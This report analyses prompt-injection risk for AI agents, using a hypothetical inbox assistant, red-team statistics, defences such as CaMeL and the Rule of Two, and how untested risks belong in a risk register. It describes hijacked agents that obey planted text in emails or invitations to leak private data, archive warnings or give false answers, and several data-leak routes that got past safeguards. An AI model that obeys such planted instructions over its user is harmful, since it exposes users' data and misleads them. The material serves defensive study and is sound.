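The formula is just as unreliable in reverse. A buyer who knew only the 63% success rate within 100 attempts would calculate a single-attempt rate of 1%, but the observed rate was almost five times that. The error is smaller when the rate is low and the attempts are few. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, Opus 5 had a single-attempt rate of 0.4%, from which the formula predicts about 5.8% within 15 attempts. The observed rate was 4.8%.

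*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) describes a way to measure how much test questions vary in difficulty. The method uses a generalised linear mixed model, a type of regression that estimates a separate difficulty for each question. The model can then separate differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question.

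NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that publication, gives an example from a reasoning benchmark. A group of models scored about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about logical fallacies. On the table questions, the models were more consistent when they repeated the same question, but their scores varied more between questions. If an agent's security failures followed that pattern, repeated attacks would keep succeeding in the same few scenarios. If the failures were more like the fallacy results, attacks might eventually succeed in nearly every scenario, much as the formula predicts. A company can't tell from the average rate alone which pattern its agent follows.

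### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming study

The attacks used on Opus 4.5 came from a competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 scenarios. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed in every scenario.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios. Within 10 attempts, most models failed in nearly all scenarios.

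Here the independence formula fits fairly well. For a single-attempt success rate of 20%, it predicts 89% within 10 attempts, and for 60% it predicts almost 100%. These models reliably resisted attacks in few scenarios, so the success rate kept rising with more attempts. Opus 4.5, released later that year, seems to have reliably resisted them in many more. A company can't know in advance which pattern its application will follow, so it has to measure the success rate at several numbers of attempts.

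The study also shows how much a success rate depends on what is counted. About 3.4% of all attempts in the competition succeeded. The average success rate per user session was 12.7%, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. The 20% to 60% range is higher still because it covers only attacks that had already worked on some model. All of these figures are for roughly the same generation of models.

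### From a rate to a number of incidents

A risk owner usually wants to know how many incidents to expect. The expected number is the success rate multiplied by the number of hostile exposures, meaning the times an attacker's text reaches the application. The table uses invented counts of hostile emails sent to the inbox assistant.

| Success rate per hostile email | 100 emails | 1,000 emails | 10,000 emails |
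|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2.7% | 2.7 | 27 | 270 |
| 4.7% | 4.7 | 47 | 470 |

Even a very low success rate can lead to incidents if there are enough attacks. At 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 63%. Anthropic announced that its improved browser safeguards had cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 to 1.4%, but added that 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

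The success rate has to match how attackers behave. Suppose the rates for Opus 4.5 applied to the inbox assistant, and 100 strangers, each with their own goal, sent 10 hostile emails each. About 47 of the 1,000 emails would work, but only about 34 of the strangers would achieve their goal, because some would succeed more than once. A company that counts compromised accounts needs the second figure, which comes from the success rate within 10 attempts.

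An average can also hide a very uneven risk. Anthropic warns that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. If 1% of hostile emails work, and each works on all copies of the assistant or on none, a campaign would compromise 10 inboxes on average, but 99 campaigns in 100 would compromise none and the other would compromise all 1,000.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit from a clean test in further calculations such as this one, as a precaution, can backfire. Suppose a company has ten assistants, each with a clean result in 110 scenarios of its own, and each receives 100 hostile emails a year. Using 2.7% for every assistant gives 27 expected incidents a year. But if the scenarios are independent, the ten tests together amount to 1,100 clean scenarios, so the upper limit is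 0.27% for the average rate and about 2.7 for expected incidents. Using the ten separate limits overstates the limit on expected incidents tenfold and could lead the company to spend money in the wrong place.

The article favors Bayesian estimates, which combine the test result with a prior (how likely each possible rate seemed beforehand). Priors meant to be neutral can give different estimates. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after 110 clean scenarios is 0.9%. Jeffreys' prior, another common neutral prior, gives 0.45%. For 1,000 hostile emails, that is the difference between about 9 incidents and 4 or 5. The article therefore recommends basing the prior on what is known, such as results for similar products, and being "candid" rather than "conservative". This is good advice for prompt injection, though the estimate is then only as reliable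 as the evidence behind the prior.

The number of hostile exposures is often the least reliable part of the estimate, because the company can count all incoming mail but knows only about the attacks that it detects or that cause visible damage.

### Attacks that nobody sampled

These calculations deal with sampling error, the chance that a test happened to include unusually easy or hard cases. Keller and colleagues distinguish a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions the benchmark included. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on a particular benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set of similar questions.

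In the browser test, attacks on Fable 5.1 with its safeguards succeeded in none of the 110 scenarios. With 95% confidence, the attack success rate on similar scenarios is at most 2.7%. That limit assumes the 110 scenarios are a random sample, but Anthropic chose them, and real attackers don't pick their attacks at random either.

Suppose one in every 1,000 possible emails from a stranger would reliably hijack the inbox assistant. A tester who picks 110 of them at random has a 90% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who finds one that works will send it repeatedly, and nearly every copy will succeed. The tester's upper limit of 2.7% on the success rate is correct for randomly chosen emails, but it doesn't apply to emails chosen because they work.

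Adaptive attackers produce this kind of jump in practice. Gray Swan's first Shade attacker succeeded in 7 of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking on, which gives an upper 95% limit of about 30% of scenarios. The stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 36 of the same 40, or 90%. The 30% limit accounted for clustering by counting scenarios instead of attempts, but it applied only to the first attacker.

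Testing 4,000 scenarios with the same first attacker would have made the estimate much more precise, but no closer to what the stronger attacker achieved. A draft guide from the same agency, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, likewise says that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective of an evaluation.

A zero can also mean that the attacker was too weak. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Shade had no success against Opus 4.5 with thinking on in a computer-use test, even with 200 attempts per scenario and no safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy and planned stronger attacks. Under similar conditions, the next version, Opus 4.6, had the 78.6% failure rate mentioned earlier. The model had changed and the attacker may have too, so the two results don't show which caused the difference. Either way, a buyer could not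 have relied on the November zero to predict how the next release would perform.

One of the largest tests so far with no successful attacks also used Opus 4.6, in a real email assistant. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email the assistant, which was built with the agent software OpenClaw, and make it leak a secret. According to Willison (2026), about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.05% on the success rate, which is reasonable for similar emails from similar people to the same assistant.

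The challenge tested only one scenario, though, and for a sample of one the exact formula gives a limit of 95%. The attackers wanted credentials, which the system prompt specifically told the assistant never to reveal because of anything in an email. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), Irarrázaval writes that a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the assistant is more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once, and that weaker models also need testing. The 6,000 failures are also very weak evidence of how often an email could get the assistant to archive a warning, because nobody in the challenge had that goal.

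## What limits the damage when an injection succeeds?

All 6,000 attempts in the OpenClaw email challenge failed, but the next one could still have succeeded. A developer can limit the damage from a successful injection by restricting what the assistant can do once an attacker controls it.

### Fewer successes or less harm

Training the model, marking untrusted text, running detection probes and checking tool calls with classifiers all make an injection less likely to succeed. These safeguards are probabilistic, so an attacker can search for wording that gets past them.

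Other safeguards restrict what a hijacked model can do. The developer can remove permissions, deny tool access to the model that reads the mail, fix the sequence of actions in advance or require a person's approval. These restrictions are deterministic if ordinary software enforces them. Approval is only partly deterministic, because the software always waits for an answer but the person may give the wrong one.

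Suppose strangers send the inbox assistant 1,000 hostile emails and 10 of them take control of it. A better classifier might cut that number to 2, while a more capable attacker might raise it to 900. If the mail software blocks email to unconfirmed addresses, the assistant sends no private messages to them in any of these cases, so this limit on harm doesn't depend on the attack success rate.

Testers can also check a bound without guessing what a future attacker will write. For the address restriction, they can read the code, look for other ways out of the system and try to send a message to an unconfirmed address. Estimating a success rate, by contrast, requires them to sample attacks and hope that these resemble the ones real attackers will use.

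But a bound on one kind of harm doesn't limit other kinds. An attacker could still use all 900 hijackings to archive a warning or send a private message to the wrong colleague, so the developer has good reason to make hijackings rarer.

A safeguard that checks actions can still be probabilistic. In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands. That is useful protection, but an attacker who finds a command the classifier misses can use it again.

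### Lowering the model's privileges

David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an assistant that has read a stranger's email should be unable to search the user's mailbox or send mail in the user's name, because the stranger has no right to do either.

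*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) connects such designs with Biba's 1977 model of data integrity. In that model, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level of trust and can no longer change anything at a higher level.

The rule would greatly limit what the inbox assistant can do. After reading twelve messages, one of them from a stranger, it could show the user a summary but couldn't send a reply, archive anything or look up an older message. The developer could reduce this effect by processing each message in a separate session, so that a stranger's email doesn't affect how the assistant handles a colleague's. Even then, the assistant couldn't use earlier mail to answer a new customer's question, which is one of the more useful things an email assistant can do.

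### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, focuses on data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these capabilities prevents the theft. The inbox assistant has all three, since the mailbox contains private data and text from strangers, and the assistant can send mail.

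Willison argues that outward communication is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outbound network requests for this reason. OpenAI warns that injections can still affect ChatGPT's answers in this mode. Because the mode takes away some functions, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it for people at elevated risk. Willison welcomed the mode but inferred from it that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly prevent data theft.

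A limit on outward communication works only if it covers every route, and developers have missed some. In one case that Willison describes, Claude could open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul used those links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. In another case, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and opening such a message could leak data by loading images from an outside server. The inbox assistant's address restriction would have the same gap if its messages could contain outside images.

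These failures are easier to fix than those of a classifier. Anthropic removed the exception for links, which closed that route no matter how an attacker words the injection.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. It considers three properties of an agent: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these within a session until someone can reliably detect and refuse injections. An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person's approval.

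| What the assistant gives up | How it then works | What the user loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from new customers and other strangers | A trusted sender may forward a stranger's text |
| Private data | It runs without the real mailbox, for example in a test environment | Nearly everything an inbox assistant is for | Little of consequence |
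| Free use of its tools | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Time, whenever a message needs checking | It may send a trusted recipient something harmful, or the person may miss a problem |

The last row is closest to the inbox assistant with its address restriction. Taken literally, the rule would also require approval for archiving, because archiving changes the mailbox, but Meta's example restricts only sending. Treating colleagues as safe recipients is also risky. An attacker may want the assistant to ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore an alert, and a message from the user's account is more convincing than one from a stranger.

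Because the rule applies within a session, an agent can sometimes switch configurations. For example, it might search the web and then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens any private files.

### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from a similar principle, that untrusted input must not be able to trigger any harmful action once an agent has taken it in. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each of their six patterns restricts the agent to a narrower job. The table shows how each pattern applies to the inbox assistant.

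| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What it loses | What a hostile email can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns the user's request into one of a few fixed commands and never sees the results | Summaries and drafts | Nothing through the model |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any mail | Actions that depend on what the mail contains | Change the text, and sometimes the recipient, of a planned message |
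| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each message and returns only a fixed label, such as "urgent" | Summaries in free text | Get itself the wrong label |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the mail, and the model with tools handles the results without seeing them | Plans that depend on details in the mail | Falsify a result, such as an address, that the other model then uses |
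| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before it reads any mail | Anything the program didn't anticipate | Falsify the data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Replies that depend on how the user worded the request | Much the same as before, because this pattern protects against hostile text in the request |

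For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the dual LLM pattern and the two patterns in which the assistant plans its actions in advance. They expect these patterns to restrict the assistant little in most cases, because a stranger's email should rarely determine which actions it takes. If the plan is a program, it can include conditions and loops, so the assistant could still notify everyone the user regularly works with, even though it doesn't know their names when it writes the program.

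Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, are more pessimistic about agents in general. They found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new data, so AgentDojo favours defences that fix the plan in advance. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark require a change of plan and include a helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in. They compared nine defences on this benchmark and considered none good enough for real use.

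The inbox assistant can plan some tasks without seeing the mail, such as summarizing new messages, but not others, such as dealing with whatever has come in today.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known system that writes a program first. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, and fixes a weakness in it. In the older design, a hostile document could make the model without tools return the attacker's address instead of the right one, and the other model would use that address without seeing it.

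In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains CaMeL with an example in which the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A planning model reads the request but none of the mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
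2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and attaches tags that record where the text came from and who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter keeps track of the fact that this address came from the email.
4. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter runs a security policy. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a policy is a Python function that receives the tool call, its details and their tags, and either allows or denies the call. Here the policy allows the message if the recipient is trusted. Otherwise, the system can ask the user.

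A hostile email can't add a step that forwards private messages, because the planning model never reads the email. It can still make the second model return a false address, but the policy then stops the message or passes it to the user. The tags reliably record where each part of a tool call came from, information that an ordinary tool call lacks.

CaMeL's developers don't claim to have solved prompt injection. They demonstrated two ways a program's behaviour could leak data despite the tags, one of them by triggering an error.

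### What CaMeL costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of the original AgentDojo tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

CaMeL reduces task completion much more for small models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had no more than 12 billion parameters. Attacks succeeded in 20 of 13,935 runs, compared with 2,322 without a defence. But the models completed an average of 24.9% of ordinary tasks, down from 59.4%, partly because small models often failed to write a working program. One model failed to do so in 68% of runs.

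Stronger models lose less task performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on a benchmark in which several agents share a professional task. CaMeL lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Even the 13.4-point loss is about twice that in CaMeL's original tests, though the tasks were different.

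The worst result comes from Li and colleagues' benchmark, where CaMeL let no attacks through but also completed no tasks, so the lack of successful attacks means little. *AutoDojo* cites this result but left CaMeL out of its own tests on that benchmark because each set of tasks would have needed extensive policies.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL but without policies on tool calls. The coordinator included text it got from the database agent in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the data to the attacker. An inbox assistant that passes a summary to a separate calendar agent could fail in the same way.

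The remedy was to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The extra separation lowered task success on the professional benchmark by about 3 more percentage points.

### When a model writes the policy

People have to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, which its developers list as a limitation. Other defences avoid this work by having a model write the rules for each request. The software then enforces those rules strictly, but how well they limit the damage depends on the model's judgement.

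Xu and colleagues tested three such defences on the same 15 models. Rules written for Progent, which controls the tool calls an agent may make, let attacks through on 14 of the models. IPIGuard failed on 13 and DRIFT on 11. Progent's rules were also too strict in places, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell to 43.8%. The attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2% for the largest. The larger models followed more injections, and their rules didn't make up for it.

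These models had at most 35 billion parameters, and leading commercial models may write better rules. Progent's developers had reported that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Xu and colleagues were also presenting a competing defence, CapLite, which uses fixed rules to derive its policy from the tools' descriptions.

Before any untrusted text is read, CapLite decides which changes the agent will make. It allows a message only if the user's request states the recipient or the user confirms it. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks. If the user asked the inbox assistant to reply to "the person who wrote about the invoice", the assistant would have to ask the user to confirm the address.

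Most results for these defences come from tests with fixed attacks, which have made many probabilistic safeguards seem far more effective than they were. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues reported that Progent withstood an adaptive attack. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they tested one handwritten attack on one small model and build similar security tools themselves.

### When a person has to approve

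Many designs ask the user when the software can't decide. This works only if the user reads the question. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of the permission requests in Claude Code, its coding tool. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that they are careless.

Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing approval requests with its classifier. But even if real users refused three times as often, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

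Adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little. The classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, and people refused only 6 of those it allowed. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Approval may work better when users are asked less often and about more important decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. It makes sense for the inbox assistant to ask about each new address rather than every message. The user may still miss an attack, because an email can hide data in characters that the screen doesn't show. Checking a draft is even harder if the assistant reads it aloud.

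### Harm without a forbidden action

An attacker can also do harm using only actions the assistant is allowed to take. Suppose the user asks it to send today's schedule to their manager. A fixed plan prevents a hostile calendar invitation from changing the recipient, but the invitation can still change what the message says. If the user asks the assistant to reply to an email from the attacker, the attacker is the correct recipient, and an injection could get private information into the reply. CaMeL can block that leak only if someone has written a policy that checks who may read the information.

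Some useful requests require a stranger's text to cause an action. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of adding a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one. The developer can limit the action to creating a calendar entry, but the stranger still decides what appears in the user's calendar. Asking the user to approve each entry brings back approval fatigue.

An injection can make the assistant give a false answer without using any tool. A hostile email might cause it to report that nothing is urgent, or to give the wrong date for a deadline. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm, and Meta notes that the Rule of Two doesn't prevent it. Xu and colleagues likewise left out the one AgentDojo goal that only requires a sentence in the agent's answer, because CapLite offers no defence against it. Users of the inbox assistant can protect themselves by opening the original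 messages before they act on anything important, but they lose some of the time the summary was meant to save.

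## How should risk that was not tested be classified?

Suppose the inbox assistant's developer has tested it with 200 hostile emails, all in plain text. Half tried to make it forward a private message, and none worked. The other half tried to make it archive an unread warning, and three worked. The assistant also reads attachments and calendar invitations, which nobody has tested. The company now has to rate both in its risk register, a list of known risks with a rating for each. It has no evidence for rating them "low", despite the good results with email.

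### Five states of evidence

The right entry for each risk depends on what the developer knows about it. The table sorts that knowledge into five states, which organize existing guidance, mainly from NIST, and are not a new standard.

| State of evidence | Example from the inbox assistant | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and failed | Three of 100 hostile emails got it to archive a warning | The weakness exists, and roughly how often these attacks work |
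| Tested, no success found | None of 100 hostile emails got it to forward private mail | Attacks like these don't work often |
| Tested in a different configuration | The model's developer published results for an agent with other tools and safeguards | How a related system behaved |
| Not tested | Nobody has put an injection in an attachment or a calendar invitation | The route exists |
| Not measurable with present methods | Nobody can say how often next year's attackers will succeed | What any estimate would have to assume |

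Each state applies to one combination of route, attacker's goal and configuration, not to the whole application. The same set of emails produced failures for archiving but none for forwarding. If the 100 emails were independent, the attack success rate for forwarding could still be as high as about 3%.

Results from a different configuration are easy to mistake for results on the product. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of its AI Risk Management Framework that lists what organisations should achieve, asks them to measure performance in conditions similar to those of deployment and to document how far the results generalise. A single setting can change the results a lot, as the tests of Claude Opus 5 with and without thinking showed. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), another part of the framework, says that a developer and a deployer may measure risk differently, and that the developer may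 not explain its method. If the company has nothing better, it can still use results for a related system, as long as it notes which system they came from.

In Measure 1.1 of the framework, NIST also asks organisations to start with the most significant risks and to document properly those that "will not – or cannot – be measured". The first category includes tests that a developer could run with more money or time. For example, it may decide not to test invitations because the test costs too much or the launch is too close. The second includes attacks that nobody has invented yet, which the developer could not test on any budget.

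NIST's *Measure* guide recommends that organisations justify each decision not to measure an identified risk. It also suggests considering other ways to track risks that are hard to assess with current techniques. NIST's profile for generative AI, catalogued on the website myctrl.tools, also includes an action to track and document risks that cannot be measured.

All this guidance is voluntary, and none of it specifies what rating a company should give an unmeasured risk. NIST (2026) is also revising it and released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment in December, under the name SI Risk Management Framework. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.

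### Why "low" is the wrong entry

According to *Framing Risk*, an organisation's inability to measure an AI risk properly doesn't imply that the risk is high or low. Rating the untested risk from calendar invitations as "low" would therefore have no evidence to support it, but anyone reading the register would assume the rating was as well supported as a "low" based on a hundred tests.

The email results don't show how risky the untested invitations are. Sakib and colleagues found that the same hostile text can work far better on one route than on another, and that which route is safer depends on the model. Invitations could therefore be riskier or safer than emails.

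A lack of incidents is weak evidence too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners again put prompt injection at the top of OWASP's list in August 2026, despite relatively few recorded incidents. A company may have no incidents on record because nobody has attacked it yet, or because it didn't notice an attack.

Good defences on one route can make attacks on another more likely. NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) calls this threat shifting. Attackers who meet a safeguard may change their target, timing or method, and the more sophisticated ones tend to choose the easiest route. If the developer's classifier catches most hostile emails, some attackers will try invitations instead.

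In the same guide, NIST considers harm very unlikely and sees no need for further analysis in that assessment if assessors have identified no vulnerability or predisposing condition for a threat. This rule doesn't support a low rating for a route that nobody has examined, because it follows a step in which assessors look for vulnerabilities. They also already know the weakness underlying prompt injection, which is that the model receives the text of an invitation in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request.

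The guide also gives an example of evidence that would justify a low rating without an attack test. NIST notes that an organisation without database systems is not susceptible to SQL injection. Similarly, an injection in an attachment can't reach the model if the assistant's software never passes attachments to it, which the developer can confirm by reading the code.

A "low" rating given without testing is hard to correct because it makes later testing less likely. NIST advises organisations to pay most attention to the risks they have rated highest. If a company has rated attachments "low" without testing them, a team that follows this advice will test them last, if at all.

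### Scoring likelihood and impact

Many risk registers score each risk for likelihood and impact, often from 1 to 5, and multiply the two scores. Suppose the company gives a hijacking through a calendar invitation an impact of 4. The product is 4 out of a possible 25 if the likelihood is 1 and 20 if the likelihood is 5, but it can't be calculated if nobody knows the likelihood.

A team might enter a likelihood of 3 as a compromise, which gives a score of 12. Another risk with the same impact and a well-measured likelihood of 3 also scores 12, and anyone sorting the register later will treat them alike. NIST warns that numerical assessments are much less rigorous when they contain hidden subjective judgements like this. It suggests adding reasons to each verbal rating, which would at least show that the 3 was a guess.

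SP 800-30 also bases risk on likelihood and impact, but it doesn't prescribe a formula. It splits likelihood into the chance that someone attempts an attack and the chance that an attempt causes harm. For the inbox assistant, the chance of an attempt is high because any stranger can send an invitation. Only the chance that an attempt causes harm is unknown.

NIST lets each organisation decide how to combine the two likelihoods and lists several possible rules. If the organisation uses the higher value, the overall likelihood of a hijacking through an invitation is high whatever a test might show. If it uses the lower value, the result could be anything from very low to high. It can also assume that every attempt causes harm, which again makes the likelihood high. Without a test result, the overall likelihood depends mainly on which rule the organisation chooses.

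The FAIR Institute, which promotes a rival method, prefers to use probabilities. Its *Fixing NIST 800-30* gives the example of an attack that floods a website with traffic. The analyst estimates how likely such an attack is and, separately, how likely it is to take the site down. When the analyst combines the two as probabilities, the likelihood of harm can never exceed the likelihood of an attack, as the institute points out in *Examining a Defense of NIST 800-30*. If there is a 90% chance that a hostile invitation will arrive this year, and the chance that it works is unknown, the chance of harm is between 0% and 90%. This method is sounder than picking the higher rating, but it can't replace the missing test.

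The institute also objects that NIST's verbal ratings lack a time frame. NIST tells assessors to choose a time frame, but a rating of "low" alone doesn't show whether it covers the next six months or the life of the product.

The company can still rate the impact when the likelihood is unknown. Without running any attacks, the developer can work out the worst outcome from the assistant's tools and permissions, much as David C suggests. NIST notes that the level of risk is usually no higher than that of impact, so the company can use the impact rating as an upper limit for the risk rating.

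That ceiling may not hold when the same harm happens many times. One hijacked inbox might be a moderate problem for a large company, but an invitation that hijacks a thousand inboxes is a much bigger problem. NIST suggests defining such repeated harm as a single event with its own impact rating.

### What to enter instead

NIST lets organisations decide how to make up for missing information. Their options range from assuming that an attack is certain in the foreseeable future to assuming that an event nobody has observed is unlikely. Under the second assumption, invitations are again rated "low".

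The most cautious option is to rate an untested risk by its worst credible impact, as if an attack were bound to succeed. The company doesn't need a success rate, and the rating won't be too low if an attacker is stronger than expected.

The main objection to rating every unknown as severe is that it makes the register useless. Text from attachments, invitations, subject lines and display names all reaches a model with the same tools, so each route would be rated severe and the team couldn't tell which to test first. Staff might also stop adding risks if every new entry became a top priority. In *Framing Risk*, NIST makes the related point that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive and waste scarce resources.

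This objection is convincing when nothing limits what a hijacked model can do, but weaker when ordinary software enforces different limits on different routes. Suppose a separate copy of the model reads each invitation and can return only a date and a time, while the main model reads attachments directly. A hostile invitation could at worst cause a false calendar entry, but a hostile attachment could make the assistant misuse any of its tools. The two routes would get different ratings even though nobody has tested either, and the developer could check the reason in the code.

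Another option is to state the risk as a range. NIST mentions ranges as one way to communicate uncertainty, and the FAIR Institute combines them by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from each range and collects the results. Suppose the company expects 10 to 100 hostile invitations a year and guesses that between 0.1% and 50% of them would work. The expected number of incidents is then between 0.01 and 50 a year.

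Such a wide range is little help in deciding whether to launch, but it shows what to measure next. The upper guess for the success rate is 500 times the lower one, while the estimates of the number of invitations differ only by a factor of 10, so testing some invitations would probably narrow the range more than collecting better mail statistics.

The range for the success rate is difficult to choose. Without relevant evidence, only 0% to 100% is certain to include the true rate. A narrower range needs some basis, such as test results for a similar product. Otherwise, the simulation's chart is based on guesses, even though it looks like data.

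The company can also mark the likelihood as "unknown". This fits Measure 1.1 well, since it shows that nobody has measured the risk. But a team can't rank unknowns against other risks, and an entry may stay unknown for years if nobody has to resolve it. SP 800-30 lets assessors track threats with no identified vulnerability in a separate table for later assessments. A similar list would keep untested routes visible, but only if someone goes back to it. "Unknown" is more useful next to an impact rating, because the team can then start with the routes that could do the most harm.

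The last option is to block a route until someone has tested it. If the assistant doesn't read invitations, the company loses a feature but removes the risk. This works well for a route that the developer can easily switch off, but not as a general rule, because part of every application is always untested. After each new model version, all earlier results would apply to a different configuration, and a risk that nobody can measure would block the launch forever.

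NIST doesn't recommend such a rule either. In *Framing Risk*, it advises stopping deployment when the risk is unacceptable. Its examples include severe harm that is already occurring and the presence of catastrophic risks, but not a missing test result.

A strict blocking rule could also encourage superficial testing. If five hostile invitations all failed, the developer could change the entry from "not tested" to "tested, no success found" and launch the feature. But even if the five tests were independent, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 45%.

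For the inbox assistant, the choice depends mostly on the possible harm. If a hostile invitation could make the assistant forward private mail, blocking invitations removes a serious risk, and it inconveniences few users if most don't need the assistant to read them. If the software limits the damage to a false calendar entry, the company can reasonably mark the likelihood as unknown and test invitations later. Estimating a range is worth the effort once the company has some evidence to base it on.

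SP 800-30 also cautions against treating any of these entries as permanent. It lists several reasons for uncertainty that more testing can only partly reduce: the future may not resemble the past, assessors know too little about the attackers, products have undiscovered vulnerabilities, and systems depend on one another in unrecognised ways. For example, an invitation that is harmless to the inbox assistant could hijack a separate scheduling agent that reads the same calendar. NIST adds that an organisation may accept less risk when its assumptions rest on poor information, which is a reason to be stricter about an unknown risk than about a measured one that appears to be the same size.

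### Classifying a flaw that someone has found

Once a tester finds an injection that works, the company can classify that specific flaw using one of several public schemes. Some name the type of flaw and others grade its severity, but none can rate the untested invitations, because there is no known flaw to score.

The most familiar label is LLM01, the prompt injection category in OWASP's top ten risks for LLM applications. OWASP published the current edition on 4 August 2026. According to the security company Invicti (2026), this edition expanded the category to cover attacks that cross from one medium to another, injections that persist in an agent's memory, and the wider damage a hijacked agent can do. An injection hidden in an image attachment therefore falls under LLM01.

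The "01" is a rank based mainly on a vote by practitioners, not a severity score. For this edition, OWASP also analysed a collection of real incidents for the first time, and the results didn't always agree with the vote. Neither the vote nor the analysis shows how serious a particular injection is.

One failure can also fit several categories. If an email causes the assistant to forward private messages, the attack is a prompt injection and the result is sensitive information disclosure, which SC Media lists as second in the new edition. The broad permissions that made the leak possible may count as excessive agency, which is third.

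CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses run by the US non-profit MITRE, classifies the underlying flaw as CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", an entry that dates from 2024. It covers applications that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model cannot tell that data from the developer's instructions. The NCSC doubts that developers can properly neutralise this input as they can with SQL injection, although the entry's name suggests that they could.

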